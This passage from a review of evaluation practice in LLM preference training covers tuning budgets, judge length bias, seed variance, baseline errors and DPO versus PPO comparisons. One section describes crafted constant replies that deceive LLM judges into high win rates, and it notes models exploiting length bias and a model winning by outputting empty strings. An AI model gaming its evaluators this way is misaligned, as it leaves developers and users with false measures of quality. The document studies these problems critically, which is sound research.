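Their own comparison shows how hard it is to equalise tuning budgets. They listed two values of β and eight learning rates for DPO, or 16 combinations. Their penalty adds a setting with five values, which makes 80 combinations if they tried them all. The ratio is also fivefold for IPO and SimPO. Under the assumptions above, trying five times as many settings would raise the score by roughly one point even if the penalty did nothing. The table shows how scores changed when they added the penalty, on AlpacaEval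 2 and on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 technical questions, with the open model Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct as the judge.

| Loss | Llama-3.1, AlpacaEval 2 | Llama-3.1, Arena-Hard | Mistral, AlpacaEval 2 | Mistral, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +1.2 | −1.2 | −0.4 | −0.3 |
| IPO | +1.6 | −0.9 | 0.0 | −0.5 |
| SimPO | +0.6 | 0.0 | +3.9 | −7.7 |

With Llama, the gains on AlpacaEval 2 are about as large as the bigger search alone would produce, and no score rises on Arena-Hard. Chen and colleagues plotted AlpacaEval 2 scores for individual settings. If they also used those scores to choose the best settings, overfitting to AlpacaEval 2 could explain why scores rose there but not on Arena-Hard. They claim only that the penalty achieves similar scores with a smaller fall in the likelihood of preferred responses.

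Tuning also affects their comparison of datasets. They propose building preference pairs by having a language model make a series of pairwise comparisons, instead of scoring each response with a reward model. When Llama-3.1-8B made the comparisons, the new data raised the DPO score on AlpacaEval 2 by 15 points for Llama and 22 points for Mistral. They trained both DPO models themselves for Llama, but the baseline score for Mistral comes from a publicly released model that was not tuned in their hyperparameter search. The Mistral gain therefore reflects both the new data and different training settings.

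A more direct test is to compare methods across a range of settings instead of only at their best scores. In *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO*, Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared DPO, SimPO and LN-DPO, their length-normalised variant of DPO. They evaluated the models on data unlike the training data and tracked response length and drift from the reference model. The three methods performed similarly at their best settings, but their performance changed in very different ways away from those settings. LN-DPO was more stable than DPO and gave shorter responses.

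If the peaks are similar, a large published lead may reflect how close each method was to its peak. But other tuned comparisons do not find equal peaks. Pan and colleagues gave DPO and SimPO similar two-stage searches. They first varied β, or β and γ, at a fixed learning rate, then tried four more learning rates for the two best settings. These are the length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in per cent:

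| Setup | DPO | SimPO | Pre-DPO, guided by the DPO model | Pre-DPO, guided by the SimPO model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Base | 10.5 | 13.1 | 12.5 | 18.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 36.3 | 33.8 | 39.3 | 35.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 24.8 | 34.7 | 27.4 | 37.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 52.2 | 51.7 | 53.3 | 54.6 |

SimPO leads clearly in the Base setups, while DPO leads slightly in the Instruct setups. DPO's best β in the Base setups was at the bottom of the range, so a wider search might have narrowed SimPO's lead there. Pan and colleagues offer another explanation. The responses in each Instruct pair came from the same model and differed less in length, which leaves less for SimPO's length normalisation to correct. This can't fully explain the difference, because Meng and colleagues also sampled their Instruct pairs from the model being trained, and SimPO still beat DPO by 4 to 5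 points.

Pre-DPO needs two rounds of training, and each round had its own hyperparameter search. Pan and colleagues controlled for the extra training by running DPO for two epochs, which scored 11.0 and 35.2 on the two Llama models, below Pre-DPO's 12.5 and 39.3. They did not control for the extra search, but doubling the number of settings tried from about 15 should add only about half a point under the assumptions above. Pre-DPO guided by the DPO model beats DPO by 1.1 to 3.0 points, so unequal search is unlikely to explain the whole gain.

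### Methods that claim to need no tuning

There is a good argument against tuning every baseline to its peak. Most users don't have the compute for a large search, so a method that works with its default settings may be more useful to them than one that performs slightly better when fully tuned. Ahrabian and colleagues make this case, calling grid searches impractical for general practitioners. In Liao and colleagues' experiments, one SimPO run took 6.17 hours on four GPUs, so running all 24 combinations of β and γ in their table would take about 148 hours, before any search over learning rates. One run of their own method, RMiPO, took 6.75 hours.

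This argument supports comparing each method at its own recommended defaults rather than at a shared β, because nobody who uses SimPO would choose DPO's value. It also requires the defaults to work well on new models, which a team cannot show by finding good settings for the models in its own paper.

Methods designed to need less tuning often add settings of their own. β-DPO adjusts β during training, and α-DPO combines ideas from DPO and SimPO. Both are meant to be less sensitive to hyperparameters, but Liao and colleagues list 24 combinations of settings for each, as many as for SimPO.

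SimPER goes further and removes every hyperparameter from the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPER}} = -\exp\Big(\frac{1}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\Big)+\exp\Big(\frac{1}{|y_l|}\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\Big)$$

Each exponential is the geometric mean of a response's token probabilities. With average log-probabilities of −0.8 and −0.9 per token, the means are 0.45 and 0.41, and the loss is about −0.04. SimPER in effect fixes β at 1, because the formula could include a β in front of each average. A user still has to choose a learning rate, and Xiao and colleagues searched over four values.

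Four settings would be a much smaller budget than the baselines' listed 12 combinations for DPO and 48 for SimPO. If SimPER and SimPO were equally good, this difference should put SimPO ahead by about 1.8 points under the assumptions above. But SimPER scored higher on AlpacaEval 2 in all four setups, by 0.9 to 5.7 points. Unequal tuning does not explain this lead, unless developing the form of the loss involved a much larger search.

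Xiao and colleagues write that they thoroughly tuned each baseline, but their AlpacaEval 2 scores for the SFT model, DPO and SimPO match those of Meng and colleagues to the decimal in all four setups. New training runs would almost certainly have produced slightly different numbers, so Xiao and colleagues probably copied the scores. Meng and colleagues invented SimPO and should have tuned it well, but as with any copied scores, the two teams' training and evaluation may not have matched.

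The same numbers also appear in the paper by Liao and colleagues. Eight of its rows, including SimPER's, match the SimPER paper in all 96 values, although Liao and colleagues describe extensive tuning for each baseline. A reader who counts the papers in which SimPO beats DPO on these models may be counting one set of experiments three times.

RMiPO claims to need no manual tuning because it calculates a separate margin for each pair:

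$$\gamma = \gamma_{\min} + (\gamma_{\max}-\gamma_{\min})\,e^{-\max(0,\,\Delta)}$$

Here $\Delta$ measures, using the model's own probabilities, how much more closely the preferred response is tied to the prompt than the rejected one. The margin is largest when $\Delta$ is zero or negative and shrinks as the preferred response becomes more clearly relevant. The method still needs values for β, $\gamma_{\min}$ and $\gamma_{\max}$, which Liao and colleagues set to 2.0, 0.3 and 1.6. With these values, the margin falls from 1.6 at $\Delta=0$ to 0.78 at $\Delta=1$ and 0.36 at $\Delta=3$. Because $\gamma_{\min}$ and $\gamma_{\max}$ are the ends of the range they list for SimPO's γ, RMiPO reuses the results of earlier tuning.

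In Liao and colleagues' formula, the weight of a pair is $1-\sigma(\beta d-\gamma)$, where $d$ is the difference in average log-probability, so β affects how much each pair counts. For $d = 0.2$ and $\gamma = 1$, the weight is 0.65 at β = 2 and 0.27 at β = 10. This contradicts their justification for fixing β, which is that it only rescales gradients while γ determines how much each pair counts. They acknowledge that β must be in a reasonable range, and that their method removes manual tuning without reducing the number of tunable parameters. RMiPO's scores on AlpacaEval 2 differ from SimPER's by between −0.1 and +0.6 points, too little to rank the two.

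Retests by other teams would be the best evidence for methods like these, and the results so far are mixed. Xiao and colleagues found that SimPER beat DPO on IFEval, which tests how well models follow precise instructions, by 17 points with Mistral-7B-Instruct and 1.5 points with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Liao and colleagues found that DPO beat SimPER by 4.7 and 1.7 points with the same two models. The two papers seem to score IFEval on different scales, but that should not reverse the order. Liao's team had its own method to promote, but it shared an author with the SimPER paper, so it had little obvious reason to run SimPER badly.

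## Measuring the result: judges, response length, prompts and random seeds

The two teams that disagree on whether SimPER beats DPO on IFEval may have trained similar models but measured them differently. A score depends on the test prompts, how the model generates its answers, and the judge or program that marks them. Changing any of these can shift a score by more than the usual gap between two methods.

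Some tests, such as mathematics benchmarks, have known answers, and a program checks whether the model's final answer matches. Most requests to a chatbot have no single correct answer, so preference-learning papers rely mainly on an LLM judge, which compares the model's response with one from a fixed opponent.

### Win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard

The 805 instructions in AlpacaEval 2 resemble requests that people typed into the public demo of Alpaca, an early open chatbot. For each instruction, GPT-4 Turbo compares the evaluated model's answer with its own, presented in random order, and returns a probability that the evaluated model's answer is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities, expressed as a percentage, so a model that matches GPT-4 Turbo scores 50.

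Arena-Hard uses an older version of GPT-4 as the opponent, so its win rates are not on the same scale as those from AlpacaEval 2.

Authors still have to choose how their own model generates its answers. *RainbowPO* (2024), which combines several DPO variants, used a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.1 for AlpacaEval. That top-p limits the model to the most likely tokens that together make up 10% of the probability, which is usually a single token, so the output was nearly deterministic. A paper that reported only the temperature would mislead anyone who tried to reproduce the score, because 0.7 on its own suggests fairly random output.

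### How far a win rate varies by chance

The 805 prompts are a sample of everything a user might ask. For a win rate near 50%, the 95% interval extends on either side by

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times0.5}{805}}\approx 0.035,$$

or about 3.5 points. With Arena-Hard's 500 prompts it is 4.4 points. At a win rate of 15%, it shrinks to 2.5 points on AlpacaEval 2. The formula treats each prompt as a plain win or loss. AlpacaEval's probabilities vary less than that, so the real interval for a raw win rate is somewhat narrower.

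Comparing two methods involves two such errors. In Meng and colleagues' Llama-3-Instruct setup, SimPO scored 44.7 and DPO 40.3. If the two errors were independent, the lead of 4.4 points would have a margin of error of 4.8 points and could be zero. But both models answered the same prompts, and a prompt hard for one is usually hard for the other. If their results on individual prompts correlate at 0.5, the margin falls to 3.4 points, which is smaller than the lead. Readers can calculate this margin only if a paper includes the judgment for each prompt.

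This calculation leaves out variation between training runs. Suppose that retraining with a new seed shifts a method's win rate with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. With one run per method, the margin on the difference grows from 3.4 to 5.4 points, and SimPO's lead in this setup could again be due to chance. Adding prompts would not reduce this extra error, because it comes from training. Meng and colleagues' result is more convincing than this calculation suggests, because SimPO led in all four of their setups. In a table with many methods, however, some leads will look significant by chance unless the authors correct for the number of comparisons.

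### Longer answers and the length-controlled win rate

Judges tend to prefer longer answers. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) compiles figures from about 2,500 human annotations, in which GPT-4 chose the longer of two answers 68% of the time, Llama-3-70B 78% and humans 64%. Much of the preference is therefore shared by humans. It becomes a problem when developers optimise for the judge, because it is far easier to make a model's answers longer than to improve them.

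Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, measured the effect by asking models to be concise or to answer in as much detail as possible. GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own standard answers was 22.9% when concise and 64.3% when detailed. Their correction estimates what the win rate would have been if both answers had the same length. It fits a logistic regression to the judge's decisions:

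$$P(\text{win})=\sigma\Big(\theta+\phi\,\tanh\frac{\ell_m-\ell_b}{s}+\psi\,\gamma_x\Big)$$

Here $\ell_m$ and $\ell_b$ are the lengths of the model's and the opponent's answers, $s$ is the standard deviation of their difference, and $\gamma_x$ describes how hard instruction $x$ is for the opponent. Each model has its own fitted $\theta$ for overall quality, $\phi$ for the effect of length and $\psi$ for the effect of difficulty. The tanh makes additional length matter less and less. To get the length-controlled win rate, the program removes the length term and averages the resulting predictions over all instructions.

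In an invented example that ignores the difficulty term, a model has $\theta=-0.6$ and $\phi=0.8$, and its answers are one standard deviation longer than the opponent's. Since $\tanh(1)\approx0.76$, the length term adds 0.61 and the raw win rate is about 50%. Without that term, the win rate is $\sigma(-0.6)$, or 35%.

The correction works better for some models than for others. The table shows win rates in per cent for concise and detailed answers, and the difference between them in points:

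| Model | Raw, concise | Raw, detailed | Raw difference | Length-controlled, concise | Length-controlled, detailed | Length-controlled difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 | 64.3 | 41.4 | 41.9 | 51.6 | 9.7 |
| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct | 13.7 | 24.6 | 10.9 | 23.0 | 23.2 | 0.2 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 | 23.2 | 13.8 | 21.6 | 33.8 | 12.2 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 | 24.4 | 15.2 | 18.2 | 30.3 | 12.1 |

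The effect of the instruction nearly disappears for Mixtral, but for Claude 2.1 the difference between concise and detailed answers only falls from 15 points to 12. The concise answers may really have been worse, and the regression can't distinguish answers that leave out useful detail from those that only leave out embellishment.

The correction lowered the scores of preference-trained models the most. A Mistral model that used DPO and best-of-16 sampling averaged 2,616 characters per answer and had a raw win rate of 34.9%, while Claude 3 Opus averaged 1,388 characters and had a raw win rate of 29.0%. After the correction, the DPO model scored 30.0% and Claude 40.4%. A model trained with KTO dropped eight places. Dubois and colleagues consider these results consistent with open models having exploited the judge's bias toward longer answers.

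The main evidence for the correction is that it raised the benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote on anonymous pairs of answers, from 0.94 to 0.98. The improvement is only suggestive (p = 0.07), and it was measured on 38 models of very different strength. Preference-learning papers use the benchmark for finer comparisons, such as whether SimPO or DPO made a slightly better version of the same 8-billion-parameter model. A benchmark can be useless for these even if it ranks models of very different strength almost perfectly.

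The length-controlled rate can also be gamed. Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except for good answers about as long as the opponent's. The regression then attributed the losses to length and raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. They now penalise large values of $\phi$, which lowers the figure to 12.2%.

Besides being biased by length, judges may favour lists or answers from their own model family. Dubois and colleagues had three models judge the same answers. All three ranked Claude 3 Opus above Mistral Large, but the gap was 7.7 points with GPT-4 Turbo as judge, 15.1 with Claude 3 Opus and 2.0 with Mistral Large. They find the stable ranking reassuring, but the varying gap is a concern for anyone comparing two losses. It changed by 13 points depending on the judge, while SimPO's lead over DPO was between 4 and 6 points.

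### Constant replies that beat real models

Zheng and colleagues tried to deceive the judge with "null models", which return the same text whatever the question. Constant replies that only praised themselves won less than 1% of comparisons. But a reply crafted to confuse the judge reached a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2, where the best verified model had 57.5%. It also scored 83.0 on Arena-Hard, against 82.6 for the best real model, and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench, another judge-based benchmark. Its length-controlled win rate was higher than its raw rate of 76.9% because the reply was short.

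The deceptive text's win rate depended on the judge. An early version won 76.8% with GPT-4 Turbo as judge but less than 3% with either of two Llama 3 judges. Its win rate with the Llama judges rose after Zheng and colleagues tuned the text against them. Two simple defences, rewording the judge's prompt and filtering out unnatural text, did not stop the deception.

These results are from 2024, and the judge was a November 2023 version of GPT-4. Much stronger models now exist, and the same texts may well not work on them. It is unclear how far the benchmarks' maintainers have fixed this weakness, and if a benchmark switches to a new judge, its new scores can't be compared with the older ones.

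No honest team would submit a null model, but training can accidentally produce something similar. The Gemma-2B model, for example, beat its SFT baseline by outputting empty strings. Reading twenty outputs would reveal the problem in both cases.

### Seeds, decoding and hardware in exact-match tests

Exact-match tests avoid judges, but many are tiny. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so one more correct answer is worth 3.3 points.

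Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, took nine reasoning models with about 1.5 or 7 billion parameters and changed one part of the evaluation at a time. They did not retrain anything, so each row of this table shows how far the score of a finished model can move:

| What changed | Largest reported difference, in points |
|---|---|
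| Seed for sampling the answers, 20 runs | 15 on AIME 2024, 13 on AMC 2023 (40 problems) |
| Temperature, from 0 to 1 | 15 |
| Top-p, from 0 to 1 | 8 |
| Computer cluster, five tried | 8 on AIME 2024 |
| Evaluation software, two programs | 0 for one model, 4.5 for another |

Higher temperatures generally raised scores but made them less stable. A low limit on answer length cut off the reasoning and lowered scores. Leaving out the chat template worsened the performance of instruction-tuned models, though some base models may do better without one.

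Part of the hardware effect is probably chance. If each cluster's score was an average of ten runs with a standard deviation of 6 points, which is typical for these models, the best and worst of five identical clusters would still differ by about 4 points. The remaining difference is large enough to reorder a table of similar models.

Hochlehnert and colleagues then evaluated published models under common conditions, using the best decoding settings for each. These are some of their scores in per cent, with the standard deviation over ten sampling seeds for AIME and three for MATH-500. R1-Distill is a small model that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers.

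| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B, before RL | 28.7 ± 4.8 | 22.3 ± 5.2 | 84.9 ± 0.3 |
| + Open-RS1 | 28.9 ± 6.0 | 21.3 ± 4.2 | 85.1 ± 0.8 |
| + STILL-3 | 34.7 ± 5.5 | 24.0 ± 6.4 | 86.6 ± 1.9 |
| + DeepScaleR | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 30.3 ± 4.3 | 87.8 ± 1.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, before RL | 20.7 ± 3.8 | 8.7 ± 3.9 | 64.3 ± 0.5 |
| + LIMR | 30.7 ± 3.2 | 7.8 ± 3.3 | 76.5 ± 0.4 |
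| + Oat-Zero | 28.0 ± 3.1 | 8.8 ± 2.5 | 79.4 ± 0.3 |
| Qwen's own instruction-tuned version | 15.7 ± 3.9 | 10.7 ± 3.8 | 82.9 ± 0.1 |

Open-RS's reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several benchmarks almost disappeared on re-evaluation. Of the RL methods applied to the small R1-Distill model, only DeepScaleR brought a robust improvement across benchmarks. RL did improve the Qwen base models, but instruction tuning usually matched or beat it, with Open Reasoner Zero as the main exception. LIMR gained 10 points on AIME 2024 but had a small loss on AIME 2025, which suggests that the method or the base model had adapted to the older exam. The gains from SFT on a stronger model's reasoning were the most robust. OpenThinker, which was trained this way, scored 26.0 on AIME 2025, compared with 7.3 for the instruction-tuned model it started from.

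Hochlehnert and colleagues may be slightly too harsh on the methods that failed. Their opening figure compares average scores with the spread of R1-Distill's individual runs, but an average of ten runs varies only about a third as much as a single run. STILL-3's 6-point gain on AIME 2024 is therefore larger than sampling noise would explain. However, ten runs on the same 30 problems give little information about performance on other problems, and the gain shrinks to 1.7 points on AIME 2025, so their doubts about the method are still reasonable.

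### Untrained models that scored too low

A method can also appear to improve a model because the authors evaluated the untrained model incorrectly. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu looked for this error in seven widely shared papers on RL for reasoning (*Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, 2025). According to a summary by Baobao Algorithm Notes, the seven include *Spurious Rewards*, a paper on training with a single example, and several methods that reward a model for its own confidence or consistency.

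Chandak and colleagues compared each paper's score for the untrained model with the score in Qwen's official releases or in the *Sober Look* study. In most of the papers, the reported starting score was much too low. They suspect the causes were prompts in the wrong format, answers that the marking program could not read, unsuitable temperatures and tight limits on answer length. RL can then raise the score by teaching the model to cope with the test format, which a better prompt would have achieved without any training. They report, without an exact count, that "in quite a few cases" the trained model scored below the correctly evaluated untrained one.

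*Spurious Rewards* shows how much the starting score matters. The paper trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several kinds of reward, some of them meaningless, and reported a starting score of about 49% on MATH-500. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.3% for the same model. Against that higher score, the gain shrinks from 29 points to 14 with correct rewards, from 21 to 6 with random rewards, and from 16 to 1 with rewards for answer format alone. The gain from random rewards is then less than half the gain from correct ones, rather than about three quarters.

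A weakness of this calculation is that the two scores come from different evaluations. A better evaluation might have raised the trained models' scores as well, in which case the gain would stand. Chandak and colleagues could not check this by running both models through the same test, because they found no released weights. Their audit therefore shows that the evidence for the gains was inadequate, not that the gains were false. The audit is also not independent of its main yardstick, *Sober Look*, because Prabhu co-wrote both. However, two unrelated papers, *Absolute Zero* and *SimpleRL-Zoo*, report 64.8% and 63.6% for the same untrained model.

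The criticized papers had partly anticipated the objection. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) discusses format correction and changes to the prompt, and provides its code and model. It reports that training on a single example raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 36.0% to 73.6% on MATH-500. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 51.7% for the same base model, which would reduce the gain from 38 points to 22. The paper also reports that training on one example gave the same score as training on 1,200, and this comparison does not depend on the base model's score. Understating that score inflates every method's gain equally, so it does not change the ranking of the methods, provided that all the trained models were evaluated in the same way.

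The dispute over random rewards is still open. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review from this month, notes that the gains did not transfer to Llama or OLMo models and largely vanished on AIME 2025. It lists three competing explanations: a side effect of the training algorithm's clipping, test problems in Qwen's training data, and the strength of the starting model. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues also found an algorithmic effect. In a problem with two equally good actions, REINFORCE behaved as expected, but GRPO drifted towards whichever action the starting model already preferred. If this also happens in language models, random rewards could strengthen a model's existing habits, which would raise the score when those habits are good.

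### When the base model decides the conclusion

In *Mirage or Method?*, which later appeared at ICLR 2026, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested several of these surprising claims on mathematics and logic puzzles. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DAPO. The table gives percentage scores on MATH-500, SynLogic (a varied set of logic puzzles) and Operation (a test in which the model applies newly defined symbols).

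| Training | Qwen: MATH-500 | Llama: MATH-500 | Qwen: SynLogic | Llama: SynLogic | Qwen: Operation | Llama: Operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.8 | 32.5 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 27.2 | 60.4 |
| Correct rewards | 71.0 | 38.6 | 42.6 | 21.0 | 82.4 | 76.0 |
| Random rewards | 57.5 | 26.8 | 10.2 | 0.0 | 53.6 | 69.2 |
| One selected example | 65.2 | 30.3 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 69.2 | 69.2 |

A team that tested only Qwen on mathematics would conclude that random rewards give more than half the benefit of correct ones and that one example does nearly as well as thousands. With Llama, it would find that both make the model worse at mathematics. Correct rewards were the only kind that helped in every column.

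Wu and colleagues attribute the pattern to what the model can already do, which they measure with pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. If a model often finds the solution within a few attempts, even poor training can make that solution more frequent, but it cannot teach the model an unfamiliar kind of puzzle. They reject the explanation that Qwen had simply memorised the tests, because random rewards raised both Qwen's and Llama's scores on the Operation problems, none of which either model could complete when given the first 60%. On MATH-500, the same check showed Qwen reproducing the rest of the problem word for word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for Llama.

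However, their starting score for untrained Qwen2.5-7B on MATH-500 is 40.8%, while Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.6%. Compared with the higher score, training with random rewards made Qwen worse, training on one example left it about the same, and training with correct rewards added 6 points instead of 30. The Qwen model also had no instruction tuning, while the Llama model did and would already have been able to format an answer. Qwen may therefore have gained more because it had more to learn about formatting. The results still show that the choice of base model can reverse a conclusion, but the reason may be formatting rather than existing ability.

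### How far this applies to preference training

The last three studies concern mathematics and logic, and their largest numbers do not apply to win rates. AIME scores vary so much with random sampling because the test has only 30 problems. If individual answers were equally unpredictable on AlpacaEval 2, a standard deviation of 5 points on AIME would become about 1 point over 805 prompts. AlpacaEval 2 also has no marking program that could reject a good answer for being in the wrong format.

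Decoding settings and chat templates matter just as much in preference comparisons, since the judge evaluates whatever text the model produces. An SFT model that rambles because it was run without its template will lose most of its comparisons, and preference training may then appear to produce a large gain by teaching it to stop. As in mathematics, the comparison between trained methods would still be valid, but the measured gain over the SFT model would be unreliable.

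There is less evidence on how much results vary between training runs. Hochlehnert and colleagues sampled new answers from finished models, so their standard deviations do not include variation from retraining. Oh and colleagues did retrain, and their win rates with the GPT-5 judges mostly varied by 1 to 3 points between seeds.

Pan and colleagues found opposite rankings of SimPO and DPO on base and instruction-tuned models, so the results of preference training probably depend on the starting model as well. A team that can run each method six times would probably learn more from three seeds on each of two starting models than from six seeds on one.

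## PPO as a baseline for DPO: how the verdict changed

DPO's reputation rests partly on a comparison with PPO, the older and more complicated method it was meant to replace. DPO did better in 2023, but PPO did better in two larger studies in 2024, and a third team then found almost no difference on a newer model. Both methods optimize the same objective, so the results must differ because of how people ran the methods, what data they used, or how closely each method can approach that objective.

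### The PPO baselines in the DPO paper

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks, with a different kind of PPO baseline in each.

In the simplest task, GPT-2-large had to continue film reviews in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier supplied the true reward and decided which continuation in each pair was better. The team ran PPO with a reward model fitted to those pairs. They also ran it twice with the true reward, once with the TRL library's default settings and once in their own version, which normalised rewards, used batches of 1,024 and was tuned more. They tried four drift targets for PPO and four values of β for DPO. At every level of drift, DPO reached a higher reward than PPO, even when PPO used the true reward.

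That last result suggests a weak baseline. For any amount of drift from the reference model there is a highest achievable reward, and DPO got closer to it than PPO did, while learning only from preference pairs. This version of PPO used the true reward, so a bad reward model can't explain its shortfall. Either PPO is a poor optimiser for this problem, as Rafailov and colleagues concluded, or better settings would have closed the gap.

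For summarising Reddit posts, both methods started from the same 6-billion-parameter SFT model. With GPT-4 as judge, DPO beat the human-written summaries 61% of the time and PPO 57%, each at its best temperature. On news articles, which neither model had trained on, DPO won 36% of the time and PPO 26%. However, Huang and colleagues' best model from a rebuilt PPO won nearly 80% on the same Reddit data. They used a different judge and base model, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but a gap of more than 20 points makes it doubtful that 57% was the best PPO could do.

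The dialogue task had no working PPO baseline. Rafailov and colleagues tried a PPO model from the developers of trlX, an RLHF library, but could not find a prompt or temperature at which it beat the base Pythia-2.8B model. As a rough substitute for PPO, they used "best of 128", which samples 128 answers and returns the one that the reward model scores highest. DPO did about as well or better. The researchers disclosed all of this, but the result compares DPO with a reward model plus heavy sampling, not with PPO.

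### A stronger PPO and a lightly tuned DPO

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, started from a puzzle. ChatGPT and Claude relied on PPO, while DPO led the academic benchmarks. They made three changes to a standard PPO implementation:

- They normalised the advantages, which measure how much better a response did than the value network predicted, within each batch.
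- They raised the batch size from 64 to 512.
- They let the reference model slowly follow the model in training.

The table shows the effect of adding these one after another. Dialogue scores come from an independent reward model on Anthropic's HH-RLHF data. APPS and CodeContest are programming benchmarks, scored by the percentage of problems solved within 5 attempts for APPS and 1,000 for CodeContest.

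| Training | Dialogue reward | APPS, introductory | APPS, competition | CodeContest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 0.532 | 38.6 | 3.9 | 12.0 |
| Plain PPO | 0.706 | 18.0 | 1.1 | 7.7 |
| + normalised advantages | 0.716 | 38.1 | 4.6 | 15.4 |
| + large batches | 0.716 | 42.3 | 7.5 | 19.6 |
| + moving reference model | 0.718 | 44.4 | 9.1 | 21.4 |

The three changes took PPO from damaging the model on code to clearly improving it. They hardly mattered on dialogue, where plain PPO was already well ahead of DPO's score of 0.611. The changes therefore can't be the whole reason Xu and colleagues reached a different verdict from the DPO paper.

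Direct comparisons on dialogue were closer. Over 100 prompts, GPT-4 preferred PPO's answer 42 times and DPO's 30 times, with 28 ties. The standard error of this 12-prompt lead is about 8, so the lead could be due to chance. Human raters also leaned towards PPO, by 45% to 29%.

The widest margin was on CodeContest. When each model could submit 10 of 1,000 attempts, PPO solved 22.4% of the test problems, the SFT model 15.2% and DPO none, because the DPO model wrote meaningless code. Since training made the model worse than it was at the start, the DPO run failed and doesn't show how well the method can perform. Xu and colleagues fixed DPO's learning rate at $1\times10^{-6}$, twice the value in the successful runs of late 2023, and its β at 0.1, and tuned only the batch size. A side experiment on dialogue suggests β was not the problem, since DPO's score stayed between 0.597 and 0.611 for values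 from 0.05 to 0.2. They report no such test for the learning rate.

Their safety results need care too. Each pair in SafeRLHF has separate labels for helpfulness and safety, and Xu and colleagues preferred the more helpful response if both were safe and the safer one otherwise. Their main results put PPO's helpfulness at 1.69 and DPO's at −2.86. But the DPO figures match, to the last digit, those of a run from which they had removed every pair with two safe responses. Those were the only pairs that taught helpfulness, and PPO had trained on all of them. The paper also has results for both methods on each version of the data:

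| Preference pairs | PPO, helpfulness | DPO, helpfulness | PPO, safe responses (%) | DPO, safe responses (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.69 | −1.62 | 99.5 | 71.8 |
| Without pairs of two unsafe responses | 5.88 | 2.46 | 92.6 | 80.8 |
| Also without pairs of two safe responses | −8.04 | −2.86 | 94.9 | 95.8 |

PPO clearly beats DPO in the first two rows, even though DPO had extra SFT on safe responses in at least the first. The verdict in favor of PPO therefore still holds, but DPO is ahead on both measures in the last row. When only safety was left to learn, the PPO model often refused to answer.

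Xu and colleagues offer a reason for DPO's failures. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C. The reference model gives A and B a probability of 0.5 each and never produces C, and the data contain one pair, in which A is preferred to B. The DPO loss is at its minimum whenever B has zero probability, so it is the same whether A has all the probability or A has 0.1 and C, which nobody has rated, has 0.9. PPO would never shift probability to C, because its penalty applies to whatever the model generates.

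Real models never give an answer exactly zero probability, but the same weakness can appear when the preference pairs differ from the model's own output. On APPS, using the pretrained model instead of the SFT model as the reference lowered DPO's score from 12.8% to 0.24%, but PPO's only from 15.1% to 13.8%.

### Separating the data, the algorithm and the reward model

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran a more even comparison in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*. They started from the 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2 model and gave both methods the same preference pairs from five datasets, with at most 60,908 pairs each. They trained PPO's reward model on those pairs and had PPO generate responses to the same prompts. They also tuned both methods to some extent in pilot runs, trying three values of β and three learning rates for DPO, and four penalty strengths and several batch sizes and training lengths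 for PPO. The scores are averages over six categories covering 11 benchmarks, and the SFT model scored 56.8.

| Preference data | DPO | PPO | PPO's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 | 0.6 |
| Chatbot Arena, 2023 | 54.7 | 55.9 | 1.2 |
| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 | 0.1 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 | 0.3 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 | 1.2 |

PPO outscored DPO on all five datasets, by 0.7 points on average, and Ivison and colleagues report that the difference is statistically significant. The choice of data mattered far more. Moving from the worst dataset to the best raised both DPO and PPO scores by 6.3 points.

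The average also combines gains and losses. PPO was better than DPO at coding on every dataset, by 2.9 points on average, but 2.5 points worse on truthfulness. Its 2.3-point lead in safety comes entirely from Chatbot Arena, where training on users' votes made both models less safe, especially the DPO model. On the other four datasets, their safety scores were within a point of each other, and PPO was ahead only on StackExchange.

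Ivison and colleagues then tried a 70-billion-parameter reward model, which raised PPO's average on UltraFeedback from 62.2 to 62.8, mostly because accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 53% to 58%. Adding mathematics and coding prompts lowered the average to 62.4. With prompts from GSM8K's training set, however, PPO reached 62% on that test. DPO cannot directly use such prompts because it needs a labelled pair of responses for each one.

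The pattern held for Llama 3 8B, where DPO averaged 64.1 and PPO 64.9, or 65.8 with the large reward model. But PPO with the mixed prompts reduced the same model's average to 58.9, below the 61.3 it had before preference training.

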